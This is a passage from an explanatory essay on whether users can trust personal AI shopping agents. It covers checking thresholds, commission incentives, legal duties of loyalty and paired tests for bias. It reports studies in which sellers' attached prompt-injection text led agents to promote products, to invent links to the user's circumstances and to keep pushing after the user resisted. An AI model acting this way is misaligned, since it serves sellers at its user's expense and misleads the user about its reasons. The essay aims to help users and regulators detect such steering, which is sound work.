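She can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop checking the agent's suggestions. It is worth stopping when the highest plausible error rate, multiplied by the cost of an error, is less than what she saves by not checking. With the approximation, this becomes:

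error-free tasks needed = 3 × cost of an error ÷ saving per task

| Kind of task | Cost of an error | Saving from not checking | Error-free tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a refundable train ticket | €5 | €2 | 8 |
| Move a lunch with a friend | €10 | €1 | 30 |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | €60 | €2 | 90 |

The amounts are assumptions, and Ana should use the cost of a bad error instead of an average one. The rule doesn't suit mistakes that would be unacceptable even once, such as losing control of her email account, because small savings elsewhere can't make up for them.

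A trial in which the agent only suggests actions also doesn't test whether it can carry them out. After the agent passes, Ana should let it execute only the cheapest reversible tasks of that kind, check each result against the service's own records, and start a new count. If it makes a costly error, she should fix the cause and repeat the trial with different tasks, since a correction may work only for the case that prompted it. Passing a trial on train tickets doesn't show that the agent can be trusted to book hotels.

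### How the provider's income can pull against the user

An agent could pass this trial and still favour certain sellers. Axios reported at Muse's launch that it carried no advertising, but that Meta was exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in more revenue. Meta also expected most people to need only the free tier, so it has a reason to seek income from someone other than users. Shopping is a natural source because it was the most common use of Muse in the first six weeks, according to Meta figures cited by Koc and colleagues.

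Whether commerce revenue hurts the user depends on how the company earns it.

| Source of income | What the company has a reason to encourage | Possible cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Less computing per task | A shorter search and a worse deal |
| Same fee on every purchase | More purchases | Suggestions to buy things she doesn't need |
| Commission that differs by seller | Purchases from the sellers that pay most | A higher price or a less suitable product |

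Suppose two shops sell the same lamp for €36 and €40, and the more expensive shop pays the agent's company a 5% commission. If the agent chooses that shop, the company earns €2 and Ana loses €4. She would probably not notice, but if ten million users each made one such purchase a month, the company would earn €20 million a month. Even if nobody tells the agent to cheat, a company that tests several versions and keeps the one that earns the most may unintentionally select one that steers users to shops that pay commission.

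There is no evidence here that Muse favours sellers that pay Meta. Meta's incentive to favour them is a reason to test for favouritism, and to repeat the tests whenever the company changes how it earns money.

### How sellers can influence a shopping agent

Sellers can influence an agent without paying its maker. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels to measure how each affected the agents' choices. All the models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they preferred. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose those with the shop's endorsement. In some cases, sellers gained considerably more sales by making small changes to a product's description to appeal to AI buyers.

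Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Manipulation worked on some models but not others. A person might also stop searching early, but an agent can compare 20 offers in seconds, and it loses much of its usefulness if it accepts the first one.

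Newer models have replaced the ones used in both experiments, so the effects may be larger or smaller in Muse or Dots. A sponsored product can also be the best one for the user, so avoiding sponsored products doesn't show that an agent is loyal.

A more recent study, *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), tested agents that make suggestions unprompted. It examined whether a seller could get a user's agent to sell for it by attaching text to its own product. The seller couldn't see the user's private information, change the facts about any product, or give the agent new permissions. The attached text, a form of prompt injection, directed the agent to promote the product, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with using it.

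GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models took turns as the user. Each condition had 144 cases in which the user chose among three products. The researchers ran every case with both neutral and steering text, keeping everything else the same. They did this in three simulated environments, including PARE's phone. The table gives the share of cases in which the user chose the seller's product.

| Environment | Neutral text | Steering text |
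|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Linking the product to the user's circumstances had the greatest additional effect. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, directing the agent to promote the product raised purchases from 11.8% to 43.8%. When the agent also made this link, purchases rose to 79.9%. When it offered help with the product instead, they fell to 34.0%. The simulated user rejected every proposal that described the wrong configuration, however long it was, when the researchers replayed some of the proposals. Steering therefore worked among plausible products, but less well when the seller's product was worse than the others.

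The researchers also ran 25 longer conversations in which an outside party wanted the user to do something, such as join an event or take on unpaid work. The user gave full approval in 8% of them when the agent had neutral text and in 24% when it had steering text. After the user resisted, the agent's next reply still supported the outside goal 20.8% of the time with neutral text and 31.3% with steering text.

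Real people would probably buy less often than these simulated users, who may be too agreeable. But the simulated users were the same with both texts, so the difference in purchases came from the text. The steering text worked partly by making the agent recommend the product more often. In PARE, the agent recommended it in 99.8% of cases with the steering text and in 42.9% with the neutral one. The study didn't measure how often agents in real use would follow steering text, or test defences against it.

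An approval gate would have let the purchase through, because the agent stayed within its permissions and the user said yes. Ana also can't rely on a recommendation just because it mentions her small flat or her bad back. The agent may have chosen the product to benefit the seller and then looked for something in her circumstances to justify it.

### Would a legal duty of loyalty help?

A human agent generally owes the client a duty of loyalty and can't secretly take a commission from the other side. Software can't owe legal duties, so the company that provides it would have to owe any such duty. Jack Balkin (2016) argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* that some companies holding people's data should have duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Richards and Hartzog (2021), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, proposed requiring companies to act in the best interests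 of the people who trust them with their data.

The argument is stronger for personal agents than for most websites. Ana gives her agent private information and lets it choose for her, but she can't see the products it left out or what their sellers offered to pay. To her, a steered purchase looks like an ordinary one. The company can see the commissions and compare millions of purchases, so it is better able to prevent steering.

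Khan and Pozen (2019) objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, which can conflict with a duty to users when the company makes its money from those users. They also worried that the idea would draw attention away from stronger remedies, such as limiting the companies' market power. It is also hard to decide what loyalty requires. If Ana orders a takeaway every time she works late but wants to stop, a loyal agent might place the order or remind her of that goal. And if loyalty means getting her the best price by any means, it could encourage the agent to lie to sellers. With OpenClaw, it is also unclear who would owe the duty, because volunteers write the harness, a company supplies the model, and the user runs the agent.

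A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could forbid companies to let payments affect an agent's choices unless the user has agreed. A court would only have to decide whether the money changed what the agent picked, not what is best for Ana. The rule wouldn't stop sellers from steering the agent with their own text, but a duty to take reasonable precautions could cover that.

Disclosure would be easier to introduce. If the agent says "this shop pays us 5%", Ana can ask for the best option from a shop that doesn't pay. But this helps only if she reads the message, and an agent that buys without asking may tell her only afterwards. A yearly statement of what the company earned from her purchases, and from whom, would be harder to overlook than a label on each purchase.

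Ana could also choose an agent whose maker earns nothing from sellers, or run one on her own computer with a model of her choice. Either option removes the commission, but sellers could still influence the agent, since Wang and colleagues' steering worked without help from the agent's maker. If she ran her own agent, she would also have to keep the software secure.

Competition would give companies a reason to stay loyal to users if users could easily switch agents. But a user who switches may have to teach a new agent years of preferences, and shops can refuse agents they don't like, as Amazon refused Muse. Users also can't choose the more loyal agent unless somebody measures how loyal each one is.

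### Paired tests for steering

Ana can test for steering by making the same request twice and changing one detail that shouldn't matter to her. For example, she can paste the same list of five desk lamps, with their prices, sizes and reviews, into two new conversations, but label one lamp "sponsored" in only the first. If the agent picks that lamp only when it has the label, the label may have influenced it.

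One pair proves little, because a model can give different answers to identical requests. Suppose Ana runs 30 pairs with different products, and the agent changes its choice in ten of them. If the label has no effect, about half of those changes should favour the sponsored product. If nine do, that is strong evidence of steering, because nine or more would favour it by chance only about 1% of the time. If only six do, chance is a reasonable explanation, since six or more would favour it about 38% of the time.

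Ana can test the effect of order by rotating the list so that each of the five lamps comes first once. If the agent picks the same lamp all five times, it isn't responding to order. If it picks whichever lamp comes first, it isn't comparing them, and she should shuffle its lists or make the final choice herself.

A pasted list can't reveal every kind of steering. The agent may favour a real shop because the agent's maker earns a commission there, so Ana should also run each test twice, once with the shops' real names and once with neutral names such as "Shop A". This can reveal that the agent prefers a name, but not why, since a well-known shop may have a better reputation. The harness may also leave out shops that don't pay commission before the list reaches the model. To check, she can let the agent search normally and then look for the same product elsewhere. If the agent repeatedly misses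 cheaper offers from shops that deliver on the same terms, she should ask the company how it selects shops. A consumer organisation could do this with thousands of products and compare the results with published commission rates.

Finally, Ana can test whether the personal reasons the agent gives for a recommendation affect its choice. She asks for a lamp twice, mentioning only the first time that her desk is just 60 cm wide. If the agent recommends the same large lamp both times, but calls it "ideal for your small desk" when it has the measurement, it has used her information to sell the lamp rather than to choose it.
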